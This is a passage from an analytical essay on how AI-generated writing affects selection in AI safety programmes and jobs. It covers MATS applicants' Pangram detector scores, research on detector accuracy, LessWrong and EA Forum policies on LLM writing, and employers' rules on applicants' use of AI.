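Two other studies point in a similar direction. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, clients on Upwork, another freelance site, gave less weight to workers' profiles and more to price in the kinds of work most exposed to AI. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters most but did not win them more interviews, because the improvements were in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who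 learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people. An employer or grantmaker confident that a person wrote a post might therefore value it more than before.

### Flagged text in MATS applications

MATS ran its Summer 2026 applicants' written answers through Pangram, an AI-text detector that Lightcone Commons also uses. According to MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, 772 of the 2,104 applicants with enough text to analyse (37%) had at least one field that scored 0.9 or more, where 1 means that AI almost certainly wrote the text.

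| Text | Applicants | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First writing sample | 378 | 7.1% |
| Second writing sample | 307 | 11.7% |
| Reasons for top three choices in a ranking question | 1,977 | 21.8% |
| Empirical track, two questions | 516 and 1,072 | 38.0% and 33.4% |
| Policy and strategy track, two questions | 116 and 291 | 42.2% and 44.0% |
| Technical governance track, two questions | 111 and 236 | 51.4% and 50.8% |

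The low rates for writing samples are mildly encouraging for forum writers, because a forum post is more like a writing sample than an answer on a form. But only a few hundred people submitted samples, and they may have differed from those who didn't.

Applicants with higher AI scores did slightly worse. The AUC for predicting who was ranked was 0.574, only a little better than chance. On the ranking question, streams ranked 5.1% of the 430 applicants with flagged answers and 9.7% of the 1,546 whose answers scored zero.

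In its overview of the data, MATS describes AI text as "implicitly penalized", but its detailed analysis can't distinguish a penalty for AI use from weaker content. People who let a model write their answers may have less relevant experience, or may be applying to many programmes at once and care less about this one. Much of the gap also appeared before mentors saw the applications. Among the 765 empirical applicants who reached mentor review, the AUC was only 0.552. To find out whether reviewers penalize AI use, MATS would need to show them the same content in an applicant's own words and in a model's.

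The research-taste test gives better evidence of a penalty. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that the 24 people caught misusing AI had scored as well as the top group, but streams invited only 42% of them to a further step, compared with 76% of the top group and 42% of the lowest scorers. The group is small, but here mentors seem to have reacted to the misuse itself.

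It is unclear how many of the 772 broke a rule. The MATS Summer 2026 page now bans AI writing in applications, but it lists tracks from a later round, so MATS may have added the ban afterwards. The May 2026 analysis recommended making the policy more explicit.

### What a detector can establish

False alarms probably explain few of those flags. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested Pangram and three other detectors on 1,992 passages people wrote before 2020, including blogs, news and résumés, and on matching passages from four AI models. Pangram made almost no errors in either direction on medium and long passages, and only slightly more on short ones. It also caught most text run through a "humanizer", a tool for disguising AI writing. RoBERTa, a free detector, did little better than chance on most kinds of text.

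Pangram was the only one of the four detectors that could keep false alarms to 0.5% without missing much more AI text. At that rate, someone who writes five answers unaided has a 2.5% chance of at least one false flag. If all 2,104 MATS applicants had written five answers unaided, Pangram would have flagged about 50 of them, far fewer than 772.

Other researchers trust detectors less. In *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), Cui, Dias and Ye called current tools "error-prone and unreliable", but they cited tests from 2023 that Jabarian and Imas consider out of date. The newer results may also become outdated, since Jabarian and Imas expect a continuing arms race and tested AI passages from models that were current in 2025. They also compared text written entirely by people with text written entirely by AI, while many applicants mix the two. MATS warns that Pangram may flag non-native English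 speakers who used AI only to correct their own writing.

A low score from LessWrong's AI detector doesn't show that an author worked unaided. In the discussion of *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, Neel Nanda listed four of his posts that he had written with substantial AI help. He often dictates a draft, has Google's Gemini turn it into prose in his style, and edits the result. The detector gave all four a score of zero.

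### Rules on the forums and in applications

LessWrong's latest rules, which its moderators announced in the same post, require authors to put AI output in labelled blocks. This includes text that a model substantially edited and text that a model drafted and a person revised. Light editing, code and research help are exempt if the author wrote the words. The site automatically rejects posts whose unlabelled text scores above a threshold, and this now applies to established users as well as newcomers. A newcomer's first post will probably be rejected if it is mostly AI blocks.

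The previous rules, in *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, asked people who used AI to spend at least one minute on every 50 words, or 40 minutes on a 2,000-word post. That is far too little to discourage a weak applicant. The rules also barred the typical style of an AI assistant, which in practice amounted to a ban. The moderators admit that they enforced it "very inconsistently" on established users, so a missing label on an older post means little.

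Their main argument for the new rules is that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author believes. If a model adds a confident sentence, the author may be unable to defend it when asked. Employers and grantmakers care for the same reason, since they want to learn how the applicant thinks. One commenter made the point in terms close to Spence's, calling writing something yourself "a proof-of-work that LLM use radically reduces, if not destroys".

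Nanda objected that the rules treated careful AI assistance the same as careless use. He said he would have broken the rules or published elsewhere rather than label his posts as AI-written. The moderators replied that lightly edited dictation needs no label, and that authors can ask for an exemption. They would not let authors decide for themselves, because even users with high karma often misjudge how much a model has changed their meaning.

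The EA Forum has more permissive rules. In May 2026, it required authors to disclose AI writing, but some disclosed trivial uses and others falsely claimed to have edited generated posts heavily. Since July, the site has scanned every post with Pangram and labelled those with high enough scores as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. A selector who opens a post can see its label, but comments don't get one.

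Rules for applicants vary more. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, applicants may not use a language model to write any part of an application unless a form or work test allows it, and MATS may disqualify those who do. Someone who pastes a paragraph from an AI-polished forum post into an answer would break this rule, even if the forum had accepted the post. For his 2025 research task, Nanda strongly recommended using AI for both code and writing, because he wanted to see how well applicants worked with the tools they would use as researchers. But he warned that he would reject write-ups that read like careless AI output.

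Anthropic now lets job applicants use AI for some purposes. In May 2025, it still asked them not to use AI because it wanted to assess their "non-AI-assisted communication skills", Fortune (2025) reported. By July it had dropped the ban, according to a later Fortune article (2025). Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* encourages candidates to use AI to describe their experience better and prepare for interviews. They may not have AI write their answers, or use it in live interviews unless told otherwise.

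AI safety funders don't seem to have published comparable rules for grant applicants. Lightcone Commons shows evaluators a Pangram score and lets them interpret it. For comparison, the medical research funder Wellcome allows applicants to use AI but requires them to declare any substantive use, including help with developing hypotheses, according to its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process*.

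### From writing to tests and referees

Selectors in AI safety rely heavily on tests, interviews and referees, but many did so before AI could write a convincing application. Nanda was already using a work task in 2024, and the LTFF relied on personal acquaintance in 2019. The clearest case of a change caused by AI is Coefficient Giving's redesign of its work tests. MATS has also added central tests, but it now has far more applicants than it used to.

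Writing can still help applicants pass the first stage at the MATS Residency or Anthropic, but it isn't enough on its own to get them accepted or hired. After that stage, Anthropic's candidates face up to five rounds of interviews and tests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*.

When employers stop trusting writing, newcomers to a platform like Freelancer.com may lose out because they have no reputation score. Galdin and Silbert's estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation better score on Freelancer.com was worth $27.96 to an applicant before ChatGPT and $46.24 in 2024. AI may not be the only cause, since the average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, and employers may have relied on reputation to cope with the volume.

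A referee whom selectors know is the nearest thing AI safety has to a reputation score. Few MATS applicants had a referee at an AI safety organization. In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, applicants with a referee from an industry outside AI did worst. Streams ranked 4.4% of them, compared with 9.2% of everyone else. They may simply have had less relevant experience. Still, if selectors gave more weight to referees and less to posts, a career changer whose best referee is a former manager would be worse off.

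Tests are fairer to people without contacts, because a stranger can take them. But they take up a lot of applicants' time, and usually only one selector uses the result. Someone can spend 40 hours on a post and cite it in ten applications, while ten five-hour tests would take 50 hours. Finding that much time is hard for anyone with a full-time job or children.

A selector could keep posts useful to outsiders by asking authors about them in a short call, such as why they chose one experiment over another or which objection worries them most. In the second row of the invented example, 220 applicants have a good post, and a 15-minute call with each would take 55 hours. Most selectors would only have time to call a shortlist.
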